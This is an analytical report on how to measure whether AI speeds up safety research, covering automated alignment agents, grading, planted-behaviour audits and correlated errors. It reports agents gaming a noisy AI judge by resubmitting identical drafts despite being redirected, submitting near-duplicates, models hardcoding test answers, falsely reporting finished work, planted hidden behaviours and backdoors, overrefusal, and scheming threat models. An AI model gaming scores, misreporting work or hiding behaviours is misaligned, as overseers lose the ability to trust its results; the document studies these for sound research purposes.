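### Why neither result is a speedup

In the first study, the ratio of human time to agent time depends heavily on how time is counted. Counting days, seven for the humans and five for the agents, gives a speedup of 1.4. If the two authors each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours against the agents' 800, which gives a ratio of 0.14, a slowdown. If only human hours count, and people did nothing while the agents searched, the speedup is infinite.

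None of these figures compares equal work. The human researchers stopped at 0.23, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they could have. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with the code for the researchers' methods.

In the second study, agents took 6.4 hours to reach the same score as people, but the two sides did different jobs. People spent up to eight hours writing a proposal and ran no experiments. Five agents worked at once, so 6.4 hours is about 32 agent-hours, and a typical full run of 150 methods used about 75 hours of chip time. Timing also started with the agents' first idea, so it excluded the survey of earlier research. For reward hacking, the recorded time was 0.0 hours because none of the human ideas had scored above zero and the agents' first one did, so that time can't be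 used to calculate a meaningful speedup.

The cost figures have the same problem. At $4 per agent-hour for model use, 32 agent-hours cost about $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The $130 leaves out the cost of the chips and of the people who built the harness.

The agents' best score is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If every method really closed 50% of the gap, but chance shifted each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 methods would score about 58% on average and the best of six about 54%. The side with more attempts would appear four points better even though all the methods were equally good. Training the winning method again and scoring it on new test questions would remove most of this advantage.

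### Data that would give a speedup

To calculate a speedup from such a study, researchers would have to measure how long people and agents each take to reach the same score on a hidden test. Both would need the same chips, rules and number of submissions, and people would have to be able to revise their ideas. One group of people would have to work without AI, since even the proposals in the second study had some AI help.

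Human time spent on the agents' behalf counts too. Here is an invented example in which both sides reach a hidden score of 50%.

| Human hours | People without AI | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmarks and scoring program | 20 | 60 |
| Searching for a method | 120 | 0 |
| Checking the result | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 90 |

If the agents searched for ten hours, comparing only the searches would give a speedup of 12, but comparing all the human hours gives 150 / 90, or 1.67. Building benchmarks for the agents takes longer because people have to block tricks such as extracting labels. If ten similar projects could share the same benchmarks, each would need only a tenth of the building time. The totals would then be 132 and 36 hours, a speedup of 3.7. Automation therefore helps most when many projects can use the same good scoring program.

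The published studies give little information about how many hours people spent on this work. Wen and colleagues report putting substantial effort into making their tests hard to cheat. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than proposing them would have, but they give no figures for either. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand for each benchmark they considered. With four to six benchmarks per failure, this could be 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, or 33 to 50 hours at a minute each.

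Researchers should report how long it takes to reach each of several target scores, because the speedup may depend on the target. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests from 2024 and 2025 in which agents beat human experts under short time limits but lost under long ones. The models tested are now out of date, but the same pattern in a new study would mean a speedup above 1 for an easy target and below 1 for a hard one.

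The choice of score also matters. In the Petri audits for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. By this measure, the agents gained nothing by going beyond the mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, so it is unclear whether the audit results level off.

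Progress on a safety target can also look faster than it is when researchers don't measure side effects. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 out of 100, but the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt without this problem scored 22.

This would give a speedup for safety research only. To get a relative speedup, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a matched capability task. Chen and colleagues think alignment may fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their experiments took half an hour each, but they think harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would leave time for far fewer attempts.

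### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Checking automated experiments could take a long time. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, examined three automated projects, each using a team of Claude agents that competed on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, written in jargon that became harder to follow as the run went on. If each submission took ten minutes to read, 200 would take about 33 hours, roughly twice as long as the run.

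The first team had to teach a model made-up groups of items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed focused. The team then looked at "check-ins", in which it copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goal. These showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to try to get a lucky score. The researcher had missed this despite knowing the task well, though it didn't ruin the project.

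The second team had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, then invented harder tests and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, and thinks it went well because the agents could not raise their score any further.

The third team had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the drafts. When the agents discovered that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, they began resubmitting identical drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Arcadia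 Impact notes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

In all three projects, the score didn't capture everything the researchers wanted, and they found it hard to predict how the agents would respond. But when the researchers repeated the second and third projects, the new agents behaved much as the old ones had. In the second, the agents again improved beyond what the score could measure and built harder tests. In the third, a different Claude model again resubmitted drafts and chose the same unusual piece of evidence.

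When agents repeat their behaviour across runs, it is easier to study, since a few runs may reveal their usual strategies. But a second run may also repeat the first one's mistakes instead of exposing them. Measuring how well agents perform is harder. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs under the same conditions, the scores varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure between versions of the harness.

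### Already practical, or an exception?

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems with a measurable outcome, so people should spend less time proposing and running experiments and more time designing good tests. Anthropic adds that agents may not need to be good at judging which ideas are promising if they can cheaply try many. Better methods for learning from a weak teacher might also help train agents to judge research that has no clear score, which would extend automation to more of the field. The second study strengthens the case that automated research is practical because it covered ten problems instead of one, and the methods the agents developed also worked on tests they had never seen.

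The opposing view is that these tasks are exceptions. Anthropic itself calls the first problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and says most alignment problems are less neat. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and point out that agents would have nothing to work towards on a newly discovered failure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many tasks that people struggle to supervise.

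Results from less structured research support this caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents managed the chips, fixed bugs and ran large experiments without help. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but the agents struggled to find a new approach when experiments contradicted them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which only ten of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers found invented or unsupported claims among the accepted papers.

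Both views fit the evidence, since the successes come mostly from tasks with a good way to score results and the failures mostly from tasks without one. Arcadia Impact's backdoor project is a partial exception, because the agents did their best work after the official score had stopped being useful. The two views differ mainly on how much safety research people can turn into scored tasks, and how much human time that takes. Arcadia Impact plans to measure how a run's success depends on the hours researchers spend defining the task and its score. If good results require many such hours for every new problem, the speedup will be much smaller than the agents' pace alone would suggest.

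## How can safety research be scored without an answer key?

The agents in Anthropic's studies worked towards scores that people had designed in advance. Much safety research has no such score and no ground truth (a known correct answer to check a result against). If a team reports that a model has no hidden loyalty to any government, nobody can look up whether that is true. A quality-adjusted speedup counts only sound results, so measuring one requires another way to tell sound results from unsound ones.

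### Expert review

In blind review, experts judge reports without knowing who wrote them or whether AI helped. They can score each report by itself or say which of two is better. Comparing two reports is easier because reviewers don't have to agree on what 4 out of 5 means, but it can't show whether either report is sound. If AI-assisted reports win half of their comparisons with unassisted ones, the two groups may be equally good or equally bad.

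In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree about proposals for experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairwise comparisons that the researchers had made with strong confidence. They estimate that human researchers agree with the final choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower, because this set excludes comparisons the researchers were unsure about.

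Reviewers can also agree without being right. If two reviewers each pick the better proposal with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of three such reviewers would be right about 95% of the time. But reviewers who share a mistaken belief will agree on the wrong answer, and adding a third who shares it won't correct the error.

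It is also hard to hide from reviewers which work involved AI. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) hid the source of each text from their raters, but it was often obvious when a language model had written one. Reviewers who distrust AI prose may mark down sound work, while others may overrate a weak result because it is fluently written. Organisers of a speedup study could have one editor put every report into the same format, then ask reviewers to guess which ones involved AI. Guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

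### AI judges

An AI judge costs little to run and can read everything a team of agents produces. But Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human choices on only 60% of the 92 pairs in TASTE. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done hardly better than guessing.

Some of a judge's errors are noise, as when Arcadia Impact's judge gave the same text very different scores. Averaging several gradings reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias toward a certain style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on human ratings of arguments to make it a better judge. The model got better at rejecting weak arguments written by AI. This could mean that it got better at evaluating reasoning, or only that it learned to ignore surface features that used to raise its scores. The improvement carried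 over to rewritten arguments, which is some evidence against style being the whole explanation.

AI judges are probably more useful for finding errors than for giving grades. If a judge points out that a test's file name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, a person can check the file name, whereas a grade of 7 out of 10 gives them nothing specific to check. The judge should also come from a different developer than the AI that helped with the research, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

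### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can create an answer key by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they did, and compare the investigator's conclusion with the behavior they trained.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models of this kind for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They planted 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. Half learned by imitating evasive answers, and the other half also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, which made them harder to expose.

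The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An AI judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. This is much easier than grading research, because the judge has the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

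| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format, from many prompts that a helper AI writes | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages, again with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the helper AI writes the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
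| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper AI, the first three tools made almost no difference, partly because agents often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Honesty steering did harm because it led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued those false leads.

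How the researchers built the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Someone who tested an auditing method only on the first group would think it far more reliable than it is on the second.

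Good evidence didn't always lead to a correct conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming contests, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The same tool raised the success rate on another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Scoring only the quality of the evidence would have rated these two cases alike.

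AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a run with nine false claims and one true one counts as a success. A company given those ten claims would still have to work out which to believe. For a speedup study, it would be better to ask for a single claim with a stated confidence, and to count false claims as unsound results. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real fault that Llama already had.

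Sheshadri and colleagues tested AI working alone, so their results don't measure how much AI speeds up human auditors. To measure that, organisers could time how long auditors take to name the right behaviour in each model, letting them use AI on only a random half of the models. People can do this kind of audit, since three of four human teams found a planted objective in an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. But an auditor who has learned the answer can't be tested on it again, and the 14 behaviours are now public, so the organisers would have to plant new ones.

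Interpretability researchers can similarly plant mechanisms. If they build a small network by hand, they know what each part computes and can check whether a method recovers that circuit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the same idea when they tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. A method that works on a tidy, hand-built network may still fail on a large trained one.

### Replication by another team

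A second team can repeat a study with its own code. This catches programming mistakes and lucky results, which are common when agents run hundreds of experiments and report the best. It is less likely to catch a mistake in the study's design, because the second team may copy that mistake.

Suppose that 60% of a group's results are sound, and that sound results replicate 80% of the time when a second team repeats the work. If unsound results replicate only 10% of the time, then 92% of the results that replicate are sound. But if the second team uses the same flawed test for deception, unsound results might replicate 60% of the time. Then only 67% of the results that replicate are sound, hardly more than the original 60%.

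A useful replication changes something that the conclusion shouldn't depend on, such as the model, the test questions or the way of measuring deception. A failed replication is then harder to interpret, because the original result may still be true for the first model. Replication also takes skilled researchers' time. A speedup study could replicate a random sample of each group's results, chosen after the teams hand in their work so that nobody knows in advance which results will be checked.

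### Predictions made in advance

Organisers can score a finding by using it to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet, instead of judging whether the finding looks right. For example, a team that has built a monitor might give a 90% chance that it will catch at least four fifths of the attacks that another group writes next month. The team registers the prediction with a date, the other group writes the attacks, and anyone can see how many the monitor caught.

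A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a team gives each of ten predictions a 90% probability and seven come true, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would get the same score.

Teams can score well by predicting the obvious, so the organisers should ask an outside researcher who hasn't seen the work to forecast the same events, and give credit only for improvement over that forecast. The deeper problem is that scoring predictions shows only how well a team can predict what the experiment measures. Bowkis and colleagues point out that learning to predict the results of honesty tests is no use if those tests don't measure honesty. A team could predict every result correctly and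 still be wrong about how the model will behave when it could gain by lying.

### Later use

If other people use a result, that is evidence that it was worth having, which correctness alone doesn't establish. For example, METR used the arguments that Cooper and colleagues collected to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used them to check whether a new kind of training had changed how well models judge arguments. The second study couldn't compare its scores with the published ones because the original instructions to the models weren't public and its researchers had to write their own.

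Use of a result takes months or years to build up, and it depends on fame and convenience as well as quality. Use can also spread errors. For example, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders contained two metrics that Chanin later advised people to abandon. AI agents may also make simple counts of use meaningless by citing and rerunning earlier work with almost no effort. A better question for a follow-up survey is whether a result changed a decision, for example by leading a company to replace a monitor.

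### Conceptual work

Most of these methods need an experiment, and conceptual research may not include one. For example, nobody can plant the right answer to whether a safety case omits an important threat, and a second team that reconsiders the question can only give another opinion.

Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about the quality of an argument. A defender and a critic of utilitarianism may never settle whether it is true, but both can recognise a serious objection to it. Cooper and colleagues therefore collected short texts that defend a position, along with objections to each, and had experts rate the objections. By August 2026 their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), held 560 positions and 1,461 objections on subjects including AI risk, decision theory and ethics.

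In an earlier version from September 2025, the largest group of positions came from books, and others came from blogs, magazines, online forums and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the objections. Cooper and colleagues included some objections on which the best AI judges disagreed, to keep the dataset difficult.

Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much the attacked point matters to the position, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue, and overall quality. A short objection takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

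One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The experts gave between 0.95 and 1 to another objection, that the second premise contains the moral claim, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

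### How far the raters agree

To measure agreement, four to six people independently rated 52 objections, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Cooper and colleagues combined the scales into one measure of distance between two sets of ratings, where 0 means the sets are identical.

| Ratings | Average distance from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.08 to 0.13 |
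| Individual experts after discussion | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5, the best model in September 2025 | 0.17 |

The comparison slightly favors the experts, because their own ratings are part of the average. Still, their ratings agreed with one another more than the model's ratings agreed with theirs. Raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion resolved all but three. One of the three was about interpretation, another was about how convincing an imagined example was, and the third was about whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

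Most of the dataset didn't get this much attention. There are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 objections, so more than half of the objections must have only one rating. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the objections. A high score on LMCA therefore largely means agreement with one careful person, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### How models score

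According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine LMCA with two other tests, giving LMCA 60% of the weight. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, where they estimate the ceiling at about 91. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and the team loosely expected the best models to approach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

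The other two tests avoid human ratings of arguments. One checks whether a model's beliefs fit together. For instance, a model shouldn't consider a treaty more likely to pass and succeed than to pass at all. The index uses 567 such checks that people have approved. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but a consistent model can still be wrong. The last test has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions involving accurate predictions of one's own behaviour, or near-copies of oneself. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, so that test can no longer show much improvement.

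A high correlation also doesn't make a model a reliable grader. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so a model that added 0.2 to every expert rating would still get a perfect 100. If the pass mark were 0.5, that model would pass every objection the experts rated between 0.3 and 0.5.

### What a rating says about progress

A high rating shows that an objection challenges an important part of a particular text and that the raters couldn't easily answer it. Such objections are valuable in safety research, where finding a flaw in the argument for releasing a model can matter more than running another experiment. If AI helped people find twice as many highly rated objections to draft safety cases in a day, that would be a real gain in one part of conceptual work.

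It would not show that the field understood the question twice as well. The objections might already be familiar to specialists, or they might refute a badly written version of a position but not a better one. LMCA doesn't measure whether an objection is new or whether it should change anyone's mind about the conclusion. The part of the index based on LMCA also tests only whether models can judge objections, not whether they can write them. Cooper and colleagues have a method for scoring objections that models write, in which another model grades each one using rated examples, but they haven't yet added it to the index.

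Organisers could measure progress more directly by asking experts how likely they think a conclusion is before and after reading a piece of work, and what changed their minds. But persuasion can shift an expert's opinion as easily as insight can. If experts change their minds after reading an AI-assisted essay, the organisers should show them the best available reply a few weeks later and see how much of the change remains.

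### When graders make mistakes

Many of these methods end with a person passing or failing a piece of work, and graders make mistakes in both directions. They pass some share of the sound results (the true-pass rate) and some share of the unsound ones (the false-pass rate). The overall pass rate mixes the two:

pass rate = true share × true-pass rate + (1 − true share) × false-pass rate

Here the true share is the fraction of results that really are sound. Rearranging gives:

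true share = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose that AI makes unsound work more polished without making it any sounder, so graders pass more of it:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Share of sound work that graders pass | 90% | 90% |
| Share of unsound work that graders pass | 40% | 60% |
| True share of sound work | 60% | 33% |

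The share of reports that are sound falls by almost half, but the pass rate stays the same, so it doesn't show the drop in quality. If the safety team writes 10 reports in 100 hours without AI and 20 with it, its speedup appears to be 2, but its sound reports rise only from 6 to 6.7, a quality-adjusted speedup of 1.11. If a capability team also doubles its output and a benchmark confirms that its quality has held, the relative speedup appears to be 1 when it is really 0.56.

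The correction requires accurate error rates, and it widens the margin of error. With 100 graded reports, a pass rate of 70% has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. The formula divides that margin by the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates. Even if the organisers know both error rates exactly, the true share is 60% give or take 18 points without AI, and 33% give or take 30 points with AI. If graders passed sound and unsound work equally often, the pass rate would contain no information about quality.

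Organisers can estimate the error rates by slipping reports of known quality in among the real ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that would supply some of these reports, in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them. Organisers need separate estimates for work done with and without AI, because a false-pass rate measured on human writing would miss the effect of AI's polish. However, deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

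### Errors that agree with one another

Grading each result correctly would still leave the problem of combining them. Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper dates from May 2026, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce a safety assessment of the next. The assessment is an estimate of the chance that the new agent is not scheming. They set aside the possibility that the agents doing the research are themselves scheming, and argue that the plan could go wrong anyway:

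1. Some questions about a powerful agent are unsafe to test directly, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge how much that evidence says about the new agent.
2. Human judgement on such questions is flawed in systematic ways. Agents trained on that judgement will repeat its errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
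3. The results also share sources of error. Copies of one model have the same training, the reviewers have similar biases, and whole groups of papers may rest on the same assumption.
4. An assessment that treats such results as independent will be too confident, even if each paper is correct within its own stated uncertainty.

In an invented example, the chance that a model is scheming is 50% before anyone studies it. A paper gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is. There is also a 10% chance that every paper relies on the same false assumption, in which case papers on a scheming model give reassuring results 90% of the time too. The table shows the chance that the model is scheming, given a run of reassuring papers.

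| Reassuring papers | If the papers' errors are independent | If there is a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

A reader who assumed independence would become about 240 times more confident between the fifth paper and the tenth. The real risk would barely change, and more papers of the same kind would never bring it below 9%.

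The same effect can cancel a speedup. If the errors in n results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging the results is only as informative as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose AI lets a team finish ten studies instead of five, but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.5. The ten studies are then only as informative as 1.8 independent ones, down from 2.8 for the original five, so the team learns less despite doubling its output.

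### Does AI make this worse?

Human research has the same faults. People in one field read the same papers, use the same tests and share blind spots, as physicists once did about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and add that error correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. The argument justifies a lower estimate of the quality-adjusted speedup only if AI makes errors more frequent, more alike or harder to catch.

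Bowkis and colleagues think it will. Besides the shared training and the pressure to please reviewers, they expect agents to produce far more work than people can read carefully, and eventually to use arguments that people can't follow. If agents also design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that uses it. They point to bad behavior in current models. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models produce unsound work under pressure, but they don't measure how often people would miss it or how often researchers working to a deadline would do the same. Nobody has yet measured whether errors are more strongly correlated in AI-assisted safety papers than in human ones.

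Another reply is that readers who know AI-written research contains hidden mistakes will give it less weight, and so will stay close to their original views instead of becoming overconfident. This makes a disastrous decision less likely, but it doesn't preserve the speedup, because a thousand papers that readers heavily discount may advance the field no more than a few that they trust.

Better oversight could reduce the errors themselves. Researchers can split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, or have two AI systems debate it until the disagreement comes down to a single point. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related. They suggest having an agent periodically distil a large body of work into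 a few new studies that people could examine closely. Researchers who write safety cases can also map which conclusions depend on which assumptions. This helps with dependencies they know about, such as two papers that use the same interpretability tool, but not with those nobody has noticed.

The disagreement is partly testable. Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research projects whose outcomes are too recent to be in a model's training data. Organisers could give people the early notes and data from such projects, with AI or without it, and compare their conclusions with what later work established. If the groups with AI made the same mistakes as one another more often than the groups without it, that would support the argument. The test would only cover questions that someone eventually settled, so it would miss the hardest cases.

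### A scoring protocol for a speedup study

No single method covers all the ways that safety research can go wrong, so a speedup study should combine several and apply them equally to safety and capability work:

1. Before the work starts, each team writes down its question, what would count as an answer, and what would prove it wrong. Where the project allows, it also registers predictions about an experiment that someone else will run.
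2. When the work is finished, an editor puts all the reports into one format and removes any mention of AI. Reviewers later guess which reports involved it.
3. The organisers mix in reports of known quality from both fields, some sound and some flawed, with versions written both with and without AI.
4. At least two reviewers grade each report separately, with access to the code and data. They record a first verdict, discuss any disagreement and record a second. The organisers keep both.
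5. An AI judge from a different developer lists possible errors for the reviewers to check after their first verdict. It has no vote.
6. For audits and interpretability projects, some of the tasks use models with planted behaviours or mechanisms, and false claims count against the team.
7. Another team replicates a random sample of the experimental results, changing the model or the measure.
8. For conceptual work, reviewers rate individual arguments and also say whether each one is new and would change a decision. The organisers report these results separately and don't average them with the rest.
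9. The organisers correct each group's pass rate for grader error, divide the number of sound results by the human hours, and publish the range as well as the central figure. They also list the assumptions that several results share.
10. A year later, they check the predictions, look for corrections and ask whether anyone used the work.

If the budget won't cover all of this, money is better spent on careful graders than on extra reports. In the example where graders pass 60% of unsound AI-assisted work, testing them on 50 flawed reports would measure that rate to within about 14 points. With 70% of all AI-assisted work passing, the true share of sound work could then be anywhere from zero to 55%. If more time and access to the data let the graders catch 90% of the unsound work and pass 95% of the sound work, the same test and the same overall pass rate would put the true share between about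 67% and 73%.

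## How much of safety research do the measurements leave out?

Scoring protocols cover only the work organisers submit, and organisers tend to pick work that is easy to score. Streetlight bias is the error of estimating the speedup of all research from the parts that are easiest to measure. It is named after an old joke about a man who loses his keys in a dark park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better.

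The bias arises because being easy to score both gets a task into a study and makes AI good at it. When a program can easily score a task, developers can train models on thousands of similar tasks, and an agent can keep trying until it passes. Newsroom America reports that training on automatically checked answers has driven gains in coding and mathematics. Developers find it harder to train models this way on work such as picking a research direction, where nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly. If organisers instead left tasks out at random, their estimate would be less precise but no more likely to be too high than too low.

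For example, a safety team might be building a filter for harmful requests. Raising the filter's accuracy on a fixed set of examples would make a good study task, and models probably train on many tasks like it. The team must also decide whether those examples include the requests that could do the most harm, but a study would probably never include that decision. Anthropic's automated safety researchers likewise worked on problems that already had a score.

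Epoch AI gave a similar warning when it examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. The warning also applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used a version of one of those measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

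Tasks that are easy to score also tend to be less messy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's account of how its earlier tasks differed from real work. Few of them penalized a single mistake, partly because such penalties make it more expensive to measure how long people take. The environment also rarely changed unless the agent changed it. METR listed 16 of these "messiness factors" and scored its tasks on them. By contrast, a model that is still in training changes while someone audits it, and missing one hidden behaviour could spoil the whole audit.

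### How large could the error be?

Let m be the share of the original working hours, before AI, that a study covers. AI makes this part s times as fast and the rest u times as fast, but the study measures only s. Anyone who quotes s as the speedup of all the work overstates it by a factor that follows from the bottleneck formula:

overstatement = 1 + (1 − m)(s/u − 1)

The error is zero if the study covers all the work (m = 1) or if the unmeasured work gains exactly as much as the measured work (u = s). The quoted figure is too high if the unmeasured work gains less, and too low if it gains more. It could be too low because AI may help a great deal with tasks that are hard to score, such as reading papers and drafting reports.

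Suppose a study covers 40% of the work and finds that AI makes that part ten times as fast. If the other 60% doesn't speed up, the work as a whole becomes 1.56 times as fast. If the other 60% doubles in speed, the whole becomes 2.9 times as fast. The whole becomes ten times as fast only if the other 60% does too. The table shows how the range of possible overall speedups narrows as a study covers more of the work, with the same tenfold speedup in the measured part.

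| Share of original hours measured | Overall speedup if the rest gains nothing | If the rest doubles in speed | If the rest gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 2.38 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 2.94 | 10 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 3.85 | 10 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.56 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 8.33 | 10 |

A study should therefore report this range and the share of work it covers. A reader who sees only "ten times" can't tell whether safety research as a whole has sped up greatly or by only about 50%. If the study reports the share, readers can add their own estimate for the work it didn't measure.

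The range also shows that the unmeasured 60% of the work is the part to measure next. If a better experiment showed that the measured 40% had become 20 times as fast instead of ten, the lower end would rise only from 1.56 to 1.61. Learning that the other 60% had doubled in speed would raise the estimate to 2.9.

Neither end of the range is a strict limit, because AI could speed up the unmeasured work more than tenfold or slow it down. If AI produced so many results that the unmeasured 60 hours of a 100-hour project grew to 75, the overall speedup would be 1.27.

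### Passing a test and being useful

These calculations assume the measured speedup is correct, but an automatic score can overstate it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scores with human judgement of the same code. METR gave 18 tasks from its trial with open-source developers to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed all of the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

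METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 could be merged into a project without more work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

Repair time affects a speedup estimate more than the pass rate does. If instructing the agent took six minutes, someone who trusted the tests would record a speedup of 13 on a 78-minute task. Adding 26 minutes of repair reduces the speedup to 2.4. METR also chose only tasks that came with tests, and it acknowledged that these may be more clearly defined than typical work.

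A larger comparison from March 2026 had better controls. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

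The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI results by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the share of AI patches they would merge averaged about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed. Some of these had poor style, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The gap was similar when METR also counted patches that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

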